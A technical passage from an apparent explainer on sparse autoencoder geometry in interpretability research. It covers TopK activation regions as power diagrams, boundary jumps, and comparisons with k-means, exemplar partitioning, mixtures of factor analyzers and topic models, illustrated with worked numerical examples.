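One can see the effect by moving straight up from (1.1, 1.0) to (1.1, 2.5):

| Vector | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Does latent 1 fire? |
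|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| (1.1, 1.75) | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | No |
| (1.1, 2.5) | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | Yes |

Latent 1 fires at both ends but not at the midpoint, so its activation region isn't convex. Its score is 0.1 at all three points. It outranks latent 2 at the bottom and latent 3 at the top, but both score higher than it at the midpoint. The region is the half-plane $x_1 > 1$ with a triangular notch in its edge.

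A region can also break into separate parts. Zhang and colleagues give an example on a line, where three latents have scores of 1, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$, and $k = 2$. The latent with the constant score does not fire between −1 and 1, where both of the others score higher, but it fires on either side.

### TopK cells as a power diagram

A k-means clustering assigns each point to its nearest centroid, and the resulting division of space is called a Voronoi diagram. A power diagram is a generalization in which each centroid also has a weight. It assigns $x$ to the centroid $\mu_i$ with the smallest power distance:

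$$\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i$$

A larger weight $\alpha_i$ lowers the power distance everywhere, which expands the centroid's cell. If all the weights are equal, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

A $K$-th order power diagram has a cell for each set of $K$ centroids rather than for each centroid. The cell contains the points whose $K$ smallest power distances are to the centroids in that set. Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of a TopK SAE always form such a diagram, with $K$ equal to the SAE's $k$ and with these centroids and weights:

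$$\mu_i = w_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 2b_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

Here the $k$ latents with the highest scores determine the cell, whether or not those scores are positive. If a ReLU also sets negative scores to zero, its boundaries divide some of these cells further.

The proof is short. Substituting the centroid and weight into the power distance and expanding the square gives

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 - 2 w_i \cdot x + \lVert w_i \rVert^2 - 2b_i - \lVert w_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2 z_i$$

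The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every latent, so the latents with the highest scores are always those with the smallest power distances.

In the three-latent example, the centroids are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the weights are −1, −1 and 8. At (4/3, 4/3), where the three wedges meet, all three power distances should be equal. The squared distances to the centroids are 17/9, 17/9 and 98/9. Subtracting each latent's weight gives 26/9 in all three cases.

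The notch also appears at (1.1, 1.75), where the power distances for latents 1, 2 and 3 are about 4.07, 2.77 and 3.97. Latents 2 and 3 have the two smallest distances, so latent 1 does not fire.

A TopK SAE's centroid is the encoder direction plotted as a point. Unlike a centroid in the usual sense, it is not a mean of data points, and it may be far from any data or even outside its own cell. For example, the centroid of latent 1 is (1, 0), where latents 1, 2 and 3 score 0, −1 and 2. With $k = 1$, that point is in the cell of latent 3, whose large weight makes up for the distance from the point to its centroid.

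A power diagram can also be seen as an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Budd and colleagues use an older result that raises each centroid into an extra dimension, to a height that depends on its weight, while the data stays at height zero. A centroid with a smaller weight goes higher, which makes it further from every input. In the example, the heights can be 3, 3 and 0, which puts the centroids at (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 3) and (−1, −1, 0). The point (4/3, 4/3, 0) is then at the same ordinary distance from all three, with a squared distance of 98/9. TopK with $k = 1$ therefore assigns each input to its nearest centroid in a space with one more dimension than the activation space.

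When $k$ is larger than 1, each set of $k$ latents can have a single centroid at the mean of their encoder directions. With a suitable weight, the centroid's power distance is the average of the latents' power distances. At (1.1, 1.75), latents 2 and 3 fire, and their average is again the lowest, at 3.37, compared with 3.42 for latents 1 and 2 and 4.02 for latents 1 and 3.

The cells aren't independent, because changing one latent's encoder direction moves the centroid of every set that includes that latent. An SAE with 4,096 latents on 2,304 dimensions has about 9.4 million encoder weights and biases, and they determine all of its cells, however many there are. A TopK encoder can therefore produce only some of the power diagrams with a given number of cells.

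(Budd and colleagues illustrate this limit with four latents, $k = 2$ and six centroids at the corners of a regular hexagon, which they say no four encoder directions can produce. In fact (0, 0), (−2, 0), (1, √3) and (1, −√3) do produce them. The limit itself is real. The centroid of latents 1 and 2 and that of latents 3 and 4 always have the mean of all four directions as their midpoint, and so do the other two such pairs. A regular hexagon happens to have this symmetry, but most sets of six points don't.)

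### One affine map per cell

Within a cell, the list of active latents doesn't change, so the SAE behaves very simply. Write $S$ for the set of latents that are active in the cell. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i \in S} (w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i$$

This is an affine map, meaning it multiplies $x$ by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The SAE as a whole is piecewise affine, with one such map for each cell, and it is nonlinear only because the set of active latents changes from cell to cell.

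Suppose the three latents in the example have decoder directions equal to their encoder directions, and $c = (1, 1)$. In the ReLU cell where latents 1 and 2 fire, the reconstruction is $(x_1, x_2)$, which matches the input exactly. Where only latent 1 fires, the reconstruction is $(x_1, 1)$, which keeps the first entry and loses the second. Where only latent 3 fires, both entries of the reconstruction equal $x_1 + x_2 - 2$, so the map flattens the cell onto a diagonal line.

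If $s$ latents are active in a cell, the reconstructions of its vectors can vary in at most $s$ independent directions. For example, if 80 latents are active in a 2,304-dimensional space, moving $x$ perpendicular to all 80 encoder directions doesn't change its reconstruction, as long as $x$ stays in the same cell.

The maps in different cells also share terms, because latent $i$ contributes the same term, $(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i$, in every cell where it is active. This makes it possible to give a latent a single label. If each cell had its own unrelated set of directions, we could not infer latent 1's role in one cell from its role in another.

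Because the decoder doesn't affect the cells, Budd and colleagues could design a training method that alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the encoder, which moves the cell boundaries. The other keeps the boundaries fixed and solves for the best decoder exactly by ordinary least squares.

When data was scarce, training the encoder and decoder in alternation gave better reconstructions of unseen inputs than standard training, both on images of handwritten digits and on Gemma-2-2B with ReLU. With TopK on Gemma-2-2B, it was unstable at small values of $k$ and still did worse than standard training at $k = 320$ and $k = 640$.

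### Jumps at the boundaries

When $x$ crosses from one cell into another, the SAE switches to a different affine map. The reconstruction jumps if the two maps give different outputs at the point where $x$ crosses the boundary.

Under ReLU, the reconstruction changes continuously as an activation crosses a latent's boundary. The latent's score is exactly zero there, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction at the moment it switches on. Past the boundary, the reconstruction may start to change in a new direction.

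Under JumpReLU, a latent's value goes from zero to $\theta_i$ as soon as its score passes the threshold, so the reconstruction jumps by $\theta_i d_i$. If every latent in the example has a threshold of 0.5, the boundary of latent 1 moves from $x_1 = 1$ to $x_1 = 1.5$. The vector (1.49, 2) activates only latent 2, and its reconstruction is (1, 2). Increasing the first coordinate by 0.02, to (1.51, 2), also activates latent 1 and moves the reconstruction by 0.51, to (1.51, 2).

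Under TopK, the jump comes from one latent replacing another. At the boundary, the two latents have the same score $t$. If $t$ is positive, the reconstruction changes by $t(d_i - d_j)$ when latent $i$ replaces latent $j$. This change is zero only if their decoder directions are identical. In the example with $k = 1$, latents 1 and 3 both score 0.6 at (1.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is close to (1.6, 1) on one side of the boundary and close to (0.4, 0.4) on the other. If $t$ is zero or negative, neither latent fires and there is no jump.

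These jumps matter if we treat a latent's firing as membership in its region. Under ReLU, a small activation indicates that the input is barely inside the region. JumpReLU removes this indication because the activation jumps from zero to the latent's threshold at the boundary. Under TopK, a latent can drop from a high activation to zero if another latent overtakes it.

The jumps also complicate training. A slight change to a JumpReLU threshold leaves almost every input's reconstruction unchanged, so the ordinary gradient can't be used to decide which way to move the threshold. Hindupur and colleagues, like the researchers who introduced JumpReLU, used a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient for inputs that score close to the threshold.

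### One latent, many cells

A latent's activation region is the union of the cells in which it is active. Under ReLU, latent 1 is active in four cells: the one where it fires alone, the two where it fires with one other latent, and the triangle where all three fire. Together they make up the half-plane $x_1 > 1$. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, each latent is active in about half of the $10^{1233}$ cells.

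A latent's label has to hold across many different combinations of other active latents. A latent labeled "Arabic text" should fire on Arabic poetry, news and recipes, even though each of these activates a different set of other latents and so falls in a different cell. The inputs that activate the latent most strongly may come from only a few of those cells.

Using cells as the unit of interpretation would avoid this problem but create a worse one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cell can be too small to represent a concept, because it specifies the state of every latent. In the earlier "Paris" example, the "airports" latent fired under ReLU only because of interference. That weak activation still puts "Paris" in a different cell from an otherwise similar token on which "airports" does not fire.

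Training favours patterns with few active latents, but with 4,096 latents there are still about $10^{170}$ patterns with at most 80 active. A billion activation vectors can occupy at most a billion cells, so almost all cells contain no data, and many of the occupied ones may contain only one or two vectors. Specifying only a few latents and ignoring the rest gives a joint region, which is an intermediate option between a single latent and a full cell.

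Under TopK, changing one latent can also move another latent's boundary. In the example with $k = 2$, latent 1 does not fire at (1.1, 1.75) because it scores 0.1 and latent 3 scores 0.15. If the bias of latent 3 falls from 3 to 2.8, its score at that point drops to −0.05 and latent 1 fires, even though the input and latent 1's encoder direction and bias are unchanged. Deleting latent 3 removes the notch, so latent 1 fires on the entire half-plane $x_1 > 1$.

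Under ReLU, neither change would affect where latent 1 fires. Copying a ReLU latent's encoder direction and bias into another SAE on the same activation space also copies its activation region. A copied TopK latent's region also depends on the other latents in the new SAE.

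## How far a sparse autoencoder is a clustering method

With the right settings, an SAE computes the same thing as k-means. The usual settings differ in several ways, some of which matter much more than others.

### The settings that give k-means

k-means assigns $x$ to the centroid at the smallest squared distance. If the centroids are the encoder directions $w_i$, plotted as points, this distance expands to

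$$\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\left(w_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)$$

Since $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every centroid, the nearest centroid is the one with the highest value in the brackets. That value is a pre-activation with $b_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2$. (These biases set every weight in the SAE's power diagram to zero, which leaves an ordinary Voronoi diagram.)

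Three more settings make the rest of the SAE match k-means. Only the highest-scoring latent fires, even if its score is negative. That latent outputs 1 instead of its score. Each latent's decoder direction equals its encoder direction, with $c = 0$. The reconstruction is then the nearest centroid, and the squared error is the quantity that k-means minimizes.

The earlier k-means example ended with centroids at 1.5 and 9.5, so the biases are −1.125 and −45.125. An input at 2 scores 1.875 and −26.125, and the SAE reconstructs it as 1.5. At 5.5, halfway between the centroids, both scores are 7.125. An input at 0.5 scores −0.375 and −40.375. It belongs to the first cluster, but a rule that sets negative scores to zero would assign it to neither cluster.

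A normal TopK SAE with $k = 1$ sets the winning latent's activation $f_i$ to its score rather than to a fixed 1. Its reconstruction, $c + f_i d_i$, can be anywhere on the ray that starts at $c$ and points along $d_i$. Each latent therefore has a ray in place of a k-means centroid.

Suppose $c = 0$ and a latent has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). The inputs (3, 4) and (9, 12) both lie on its ray, so latent values of 5 and 15 reconstruct them perfectly. A single centroid for both would be at (6, 8), with a squared error of 25 for each. k-means would reduce this error by giving each input its own cluster, but a second latent would not improve the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE groups inputs by their direction from $c$, and the latent's value gives their distance in that direction. If two concepts lie in the same direction at different distances, one latent covers both.

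If the encoder and decoder directions are equal, all have length 1, and the biases are zero, the latent with the highest positive score still has the ray nearest to $x$. The score is then $d_i \cdot x$. When it is positive, the squared distance from $x$ to the ray is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d_i \cdot x)^2$, so a higher score means a smaller distance.

This link is older than SAEs for language models. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a dictionary of vectors. It alternates between approximating each data point with a combination of a few dictionary vectors and using a singular value decomposition to update each vector along with its coefficients. If each point may use only one vector, with a coefficient of 1, K-SVD reduces to k-means. When points may use several vectors, K-SVD searches for a good combination for each point, while an SAE has to find one in a single pass through its encoder.

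Some researchers deliberately choose settings close to clustering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a TopK SAE with very few latents and a low $k$ to sort the sentences that models produce while reasoning. The researchers set the number of latents to the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect to find, and $k$ limits how many can be active in one sentence. They call this "a subspace clustering method", in which each group of sentences lies near its own low-dimensional subspace.

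### Regions with their own axes

k-means replaces every input in a cluster with the same point. Budd and colleagues describe it as an autoencoder whose encoder outputs only the number of the region that contains $x$, and whose decoder returns that region's mean. An SAE generalizes this, because its reconstruction can vary within a region and it can have far more regions than latents.

The regions in this comparison are cells, not the activation regions of individual latents. With $k = 1$ the two are the same, since each cell has one active latent. With $k = 80$, a cell contains only the inputs that share all 80 active latents. The generalization therefore applies to cells and doesn't directly support treating each latent as a cluster.

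Budd and colleagues also work out the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region, if every region can have its own map and doesn't have to share a dictionary with the others. The best map for a region turns out to be principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which data varies most. For a region with mean $\bar{x}_i$, the reconstruction is

$$G(x) = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \left(\xi_\ell \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\right) \xi_\ell$$

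where $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_{K_i}$ are the region's $K_i$ axes of greatest variance. The best $K_i$ is the number of axes whose variance exceeds $\lambda$, the penalty for each active entry in the code. Suppose a region has variances of 5, 2 and 0.3 along its three axes, and $\lambda = 1$. Keeping two axes costs 0.3 in squared error and 2 in penalties, for a total of 2.3 per input. Keeping one costs 3.3 and keeping all three costs 3. A region where the data varies in many directions gets more axes than one where it is nearly flat.

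For any given set of regions, this autoencoder is at least as accurate as an SAE with the same number of active entries in each region, because the SAE's maps are among the options in the optimization. But its code is much harder to interpret because each region has its own axes, so the third entry might track verb tense in one region and punctuation in another. An SAE latent adds a multiple of the same vector in every region where it fires, and Budd and colleagues conclude that SAEs give up some accuracy for this shared dictionary.

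In a small check on 100 points from three clusters in the plane, TopK SAEs consistently had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one PCA axis added in each cluster.

The theorem is less informative about real SAEs than it looks. An SAE with 4,096 latents can have about $10^{1233}$ cells, nearly all of them empty, and nobody could fit a separate PCA to each. A practical local method has thousands of regions. We need experiments to find out whether a few thousand independent maps reconstruct better than the SAE's far larger number of linked maps.

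### What k-means recovers

The point-cloud experiments mentioned earlier, in which SAEs with $k = 1$ recover visible clusters in the plane, depend heavily on how the experimenter recoded the points. If an SAE is trained directly on the coordinates, each latent can only divide the plane along a straight line. The recoding replaces the coordinates with 100 numbers, one for each anchor point, and each number falls towards zero as the distance to its anchor grows. Far from all the anchors, every number is close to zero, so a half-space in the 100-dimensional space can correspond to a bounded patch of the plane.

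The SAE also started with the right number of latents, one for each true cluster. Adding latents until reconstruction stopped improving gave the right number for five simple blobs but not for the harder shapes. On "lollipops", which are round blobs with thin stems, the SAE separated the blobs from the stems but put the boundary in the wrong place. The experiments include no standard clustering method run on the same recoded points, so the recoding may account for most of the SAE's success.

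Real activation vectors are a harder test. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centroids explained 72–87% of the variance. Explained variance is the share of the vectors' total squared distance from their mean that the reconstruction accounts for. Basic SAEs with the same number of latents explain a comparable share, and better SAEs often explain more than 90%.

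In the first version of this result, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match. Readers who tried to reproduce it found that the calculation defined explained variance differently from the SAE scores, which made a large difference. It had also not subtracted the mean, though this had little effect. After the correction, the experimenter no longer counted the result as evidence for or against SAEs.

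In a replication on GPT-2, 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. The SAE leaves less than half as much variance unexplained, but it uses far more information. Selecting one of 3,072 centroids takes about 12 bits. If the SAE also had 3,072 latents, selecting 32 of them would take about 253 bits, and recording their activation values would take more.

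K-means also reportedly explained 70–85% of the variance in random data, but the experimenter had not checked the code. If the figure is right, a high score for k-means may have little to do with clusters. But it can't be right for noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions. Choosing one of 16,384 centroids gives 14 bits of information about a vector, and rate-distortion theory, which limits how well a given number of bits can describe data, then allows only about 4% explained variance on new vectors. Random data with most of its variance in a few directions could score far higher, and real activation vectors often have that shape. So either the random data had that shape too or the code was wrong. If the random data did have that shape, the Pythia result would mostly reflect those few directions, with or without any clusters.

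A 2026 experiment, also informal, tested whether clusters are interpretable. It used k-means to sort activation vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials, another language model saw one set of 20 excerpts from a single cluster and one set of 20 excerpts from 20 different clusters, and had to pick out the single-cluster set. It was right about 97% of the time with clusters and about 79% of the time with the latents of an SAE in their place, where guessing would give 50%.

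However, the excerpts were chosen much more selectively for k-means than for the SAE. At the level of 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, and the judge saw the 20 most typical, or about the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 latents with about 39 candidates each, by the experimenter's estimate, so the top 20 were about half of the candidates and included many weak activations. Drawing the same top percentage from both would make the test fairer. The current test shows that the cores of k-means clusters are very coherent, but it gives little information about the inputs near their edges.

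The experimenter also replaced single activation vectors with a cluster's centroid, rescaled to keep the original vector's distance from the overall mean. In one example, the model continued a prompt ending in "import java" as if it ended in "org". In another, it continued a sentence that broke off at "was" as if the sentence had just finished. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the model can use at least some centroids as if they were its own activation vectors.

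The clusters also show a drawback of hard membership. The word "in" has one cluster for uses after a verb, another for medical text, and another for the start of a sentence. An SAE could represent all three with one latent for the word and others for the context.

### Exemplar Partitioning

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) is a more complete attempt to do interpretability with clusters. The method subtracts a fixed centre from each activation vector and scales the result to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then goes through the vectors one batch at a time. A vector close enough to an existing exemplar joins the nearest exemplar's region, and any other vector becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a full batch, normally 16,384 vectors, produces no new exemplars. The user chooses the distance threshold, which determines the number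 of regions.

Exemplars are real activation vectors and never move. Rumbelow found that moving averages often drifted towards the overall mean and formed huge regions that absorbed most of the data. The method still stores each region's mean for later use.

The AxBench benchmark tests how well a detector separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive text gets a higher value than a random negative one. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to pick the best of 5,796 regions in the language model Gemma-2-2B-it, then tested it on new texts. The chosen regions averaged 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE latents picked the same way and 0.946 for probes trained on the labels. Building the regions took about a thousandth of the tokens used to train the SAE.

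This is weaker evidence for clusters than it may seem, because the detector takes the highest cosine similarity between any token in the text and the region's mean, whether or not the token is inside the region. Clustering has found a useful direction, and the detector uses that direction rather than membership in the region. Replacing the mean with the exemplar lowers the score to 0.832. The benchmark is also fairly easy, since a classifier that uses only which words occur in a text reaches 0.931.

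Another of Rumbelow's tests does depend on membership. She represented each text by the share of its tokens in each region, then trained linear classifiers to predict attributes such as profession or sentiment. With 203 regions, the classifiers reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activation vectors (0.786 versus 0.959), and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5%. These percentages overstate how well the regions perform, because guessing also gets some answers right. If guessing scores 0.5, the classifiers with 203 regions achieve about 62% of the activation-vector classifiers' improvement over guessing, and those with 20,295 regions achieve about 80%.

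Regions can group prompts by something as abstract as whether a request is harmful. Rumbelow built separate regions for the final tokens of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the versions trained to follow instructions, 99–100% of harmful prompts fell in regions with no benign ones at the best layer, compared with at most 23% in the original Gemma and 53% in the original Llama. The harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets, but clustering them by their words alone put only 27% of harmful prompts in purely harmful clusters. A prompt's region didn't determine whether the model would answer it, however. Llama answered 78 of the harmful prompts, 75 of which were in purely harmful regions.

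The method is much worse at reconstruction. With 203 regions, a single multiple of the region's direction explains about half the variance. When Rumbelow tried to change one attribute of an entity by editing its region, the success score was about 0.06 out of 1.

Its regions also match SAE latents poorly. For each region, she compared the 100 tokens most similar to its direction with the top 100 tokens of the best-matching latent. The average F1 was between 0.25 and 0.34, depending on the settings, and only 7–20% of regions had a match with an F1 above 0.5. A region may still cover the same concept as a latent but rank tokens differently.

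Because the first vector to arrive becomes the exemplar, the regions depend on the order of the data. Rumbelow built the regions with five different data orders and matched up their means. The most stable fifth of regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80–0.83 across orders, and the least stable fifth had 0.59–0.62. A statistic based on a region's size and coherence predicts fairly well which regions will be stable. Similarly, training the same SAE from a different random start changes its latents.

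The method's deepest limitation appears in a toy experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", where it didn't isolate the colour in brackets from the final colour. A loose threshold produced three regions, one for each final colour, and a tighter threshold produced six, one for each ordered pair of colours. Using the distances to several exemplars doesn't solve this, because a vector near both A and B isn't necessarily their sum.

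### Where latents stop behaving like clusters

Suppose texts come in 50 languages and on 200 topics, and every combination occurs. A hard clustering, which puts each text in exactly one cluster, needs 10,000 clusters to record both properties. An SAE needs 250 latents, because one latent for the language and one for the topic can fire together. Each further property multiplies the number of clusters but only adds to the number of latents. This is the main reason to expect that a hard clustering, however interpretable its clusters, can't replace an SAE with many active latents.

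Clusters can overlap, but a sparse autoencoder also adds directions together, which is harder to reconcile with clustering. A cluster's centroid is a typical member, while a decoder direction is only one component of the inputs that contain it. In the "Paris" example, the "France" latent has the direction (0, 1, 0), and the vector for "Paris" is (2, 1, 0). If "France" fired only on French cities with similar vectors, their mean would be close to (2, 1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the latent's direction. Someone who treated the decoder direction as a centroid would wrongly expect a typical input to point in that direction.

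Activation values also differ from degrees of membership in a soft clustering. Membership is usually highest near the middle of a cluster, but the half-space where a ReLU latent fires has no middle.

Latents that fire very often look the least like clusters. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. If both pairs of directions are exactly opposite, the product is (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with which this product was above 0.9.

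Latent values can't be negative, so a single latent can only represent positions on one half of a line, and covering both halves takes two. The pair works like one coordinate with a positive and a negative side, and neither latent can usefully be considered a group of inputs.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that dense latents come from the activations themselves rather than from an accident of training. They took activation vectors from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions that the dense latents used, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Hardly any dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer also didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

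Some dense latents have identifiable functions. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Another fires on 16% of tokens and makes next tokens that begin with R more likely. In a late layer, about 40% of dense latents have encoder directions that overlap noticeably with a small group of directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. The activation of one pair of these latents correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about its prediction.

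Others seem to have no fixed concept. One pair in the middle of the model switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of such a pair and asked a judge which latent's examples the result resembled. For 11 of the pairs where steering worked best, the judge answered "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may still track some general property that is hard to describe. But if a latent's meaning depends on the text, no single set of inputs could serve as its cluster.

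### Directions or regions

The question of how far an SAE is a clustering method comes from a disagreement about activation space. SAEs are based on the assumption that a vector is a sum of directions that mean the same thing everywhere. The alternative is that vectors gather in regions, and that directions have a meaning only inside a region.

The most thorough case for regions so far comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that describes each vector as

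$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centroid of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are the region's own axes, $z$ is the position along those axes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. MFA resembles the autoencoder in the theorem by Budd and colleagues in that both have regions with local axes, but in MFA every region has the same number of axes. MFA gives each input a probability for every region. These probabilities express uncertainty about which single region the input came from, so an input with a probability of 60% for one region and 40% for another is a borderline case, not a member of both.

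Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, and ten axes per region, on 100 million activation vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers film and television genres, and its axes distinguish fantasy, sitcoms and spy stories. A narrower region centres on the word "National" and has axes for sports leagues and for committees. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text.

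Like latents, regions don't match concepts one to one. Shafran and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions in a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

They report that, weighted by size, 96% of an MFA reconstruction consists of interpretable parts, compared with 29% for SAEs. I would not read much into the exact gap, because the two methods were tested differently.

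An MFA reconstruction has two parts, a centroid and an offset within the region. The offset passed if the input's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the most distant members lacked. For an SAE, a judge checked each active latent against an existing, automatically generated description, so a poor description counted against the latent.

The causal tests are more informative. One benchmark checks whether a method can find the part of a vector that holds a particular fact, such as a city's continent, and change that fact without changing others. On Gemma-2-2B, MFA scored higher than the SAE for continents (85.7 to 71.7), languages (64.0 to 58.9) and countries (60.0 to 56.1). It also scored higher on a task involving the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (80.2 to 64.9).

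Shafran and colleagues then repeated these tests with the centroids alone. The score for continents stayed at 86, but the score for the position of the answer fell from 80 to 39. So the centroid seems to be enough to identify a city's continent, but identifying the position of an answer seems to depend on variation within regions.

MFA also steered better than SAE latents in most settings. Moving a vector towards a centroid gave a median score about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, though one Llama layer was an exception. Prompting the model worked better than either method.

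These results show that regions are useful, but not that directions lack a global meaning. MFA fits the axes of each region separately. If the same direction for verb tense existed in 1,000 regions, MFA would have to learn it 1,000 times, and its scores wouldn't reveal the repetition. A better test is whether a direction has the same effect in different regions. The latents that switch topics from text to text are evidence that some directions don't have the same effect everywhere. The toy experiment with colours supports shared directions, because it shows how quickly regions multiply when properties combine freely, and in that case shared directions give the most compact description.

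### Latents as topics

Mixed membership lies between these two. Topic models, for example, describe a document as a mixture of topics, such as 70% politics and 30% economics, so the document belongs to several topics at once, to different degrees. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known topic model, each word comes from a topic drawn in these proportions.

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, adapt LDA to vectors. Each topic has a direction, and a document's vector is the sum of many small contributions along the directions of its topics. They assume that the contributions are numerous and tiny, that those from one topic all point the same way, and that the strengths of different topics are independent. The vector is then

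$$x = s\,W\theta + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\theta$ lists the topic proportions, $s$ is the total strength, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

Now write $a = s\theta$ for the strength of each topic. Suppose that all mixtures are equally likely in advance and that $s$ has an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$. The most probable strengths for a given $x$ are those that minimize

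$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k$$

The penalty takes this form because the proportions add up to one, so the strengths sum to $s$. This is the training loss of a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, where $a$ is the list of latent values and $W$ contains the decoder directions. A similar argument applies to TopK SAEs.

One step in the derivation is questionable because the parameter $\kappa$ has to be large for the contributions to match the document's true topic proportions, but has to equal 1 to produce the L1 penalty. The derivation also leaves out the encoder, which has to estimate the most probable strengths in a single pass.

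The topic model starts from the linear representation hypothesis, so it has the same geometry as the directions view, but it treats latent values as proportions. The values of 1.9 for "cities" and 0.9 for "France" would make "Paris" about 68% cities and 32% France. Unlike k-means and MFA, this allows several graded memberships at once. But Girrbach and Akata caution that activation strength doesn't always match a topic's importance, so the percentages may not mean much.

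They tested the idea by merging an SAE's latents into topics and listing the most typical words for each. A judge then saw five words from one topic and one intruder from another. With 50 topics, averaged over five text datasets, the judge found the intruder 54% of the time for the SAE's topics, compared with 45% for the best competing topic model and about 17% for guessing. With 500 topics, the judge found it 40% of the time for the SAE and 32% for the best competitor.

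These SAEs worked on vectors for whole documents, which are naturally described as mixtures of themes. That description fits a single token less well, because the token's active latents may track its grammar or its position in the sentence. Girrbach and Akata also conclude that latents are themes and not directions for steering a model, but their derivation concerns only reconstruction, so it can't show what a network does with a direction.

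Dense latents also make poor topics, because a latent that fires on half of all tokens would be a topic that covers half of all text. When Girrbach and Akata used their topics to compare image datasets, they first removed every topic that was active on more than 30% of the images.

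## Concepts that need several latents

Some concepts match no single latent well but do match a joint region, where a few chosen latents all fire. The test for whether an input belongs to such a concept is whether *all* of those latents fire. Other concepts are spread across latents that each fire on a different part of the concept and rarely fire together, so the test is whether *any* of them fires.

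### When all the latents must fire

Zhang and colleagues work out when ReLU latents can separate a concept, meaning they include all its members and exclude everything else in the data. The answer depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

For a finite dataset, one latent can separate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the members and the convex hull of the non-members do not meet. A latent's score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its scores at those points. So if the latent fires on every member and no non-member, its score is positive throughout the members' hull and zero or negative throughout the non-members' hull, which means the hulls cannot share a point. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, we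 can take the closest pair of points, one from each hull, and place the boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them.

Suppose a concept has one member, at (0, 0), and there are four non-members, at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The member is halfway between each opposite pair of non-members, so any latent that fires on it must also fire on at least one non-member from each pair. Its precision is therefore at most one third, and its F1 is at most 0.5.

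Two latents can solve this problem:

$$z_1 = 1.5 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = 1.5 + x_1 + x_2$$

Latent 1 scores −0.5 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and latent 2 scores −0.5 at (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Both fire only at (0, 0), so the joint region has an F1 of 1. Someone looking at either latent alone would see it fire on three points, two of them wrong.

Several latents can jointly separate a concept's members from its non-members if and only if the members' hull contains no non-members. This condition is weaker than the one for a single latent because the non-members' hull doesn't matter. It is necessary because any half-space that contains all the members also contains their hull, and so does the overlap of several such half-spaces (ReLU cells are convex for the same reason). It is sufficient because a flat boundary can separate any non-member outside the hull from the entire hull. One latent per non-member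 is therefore always enough, and usually far fewer are needed.

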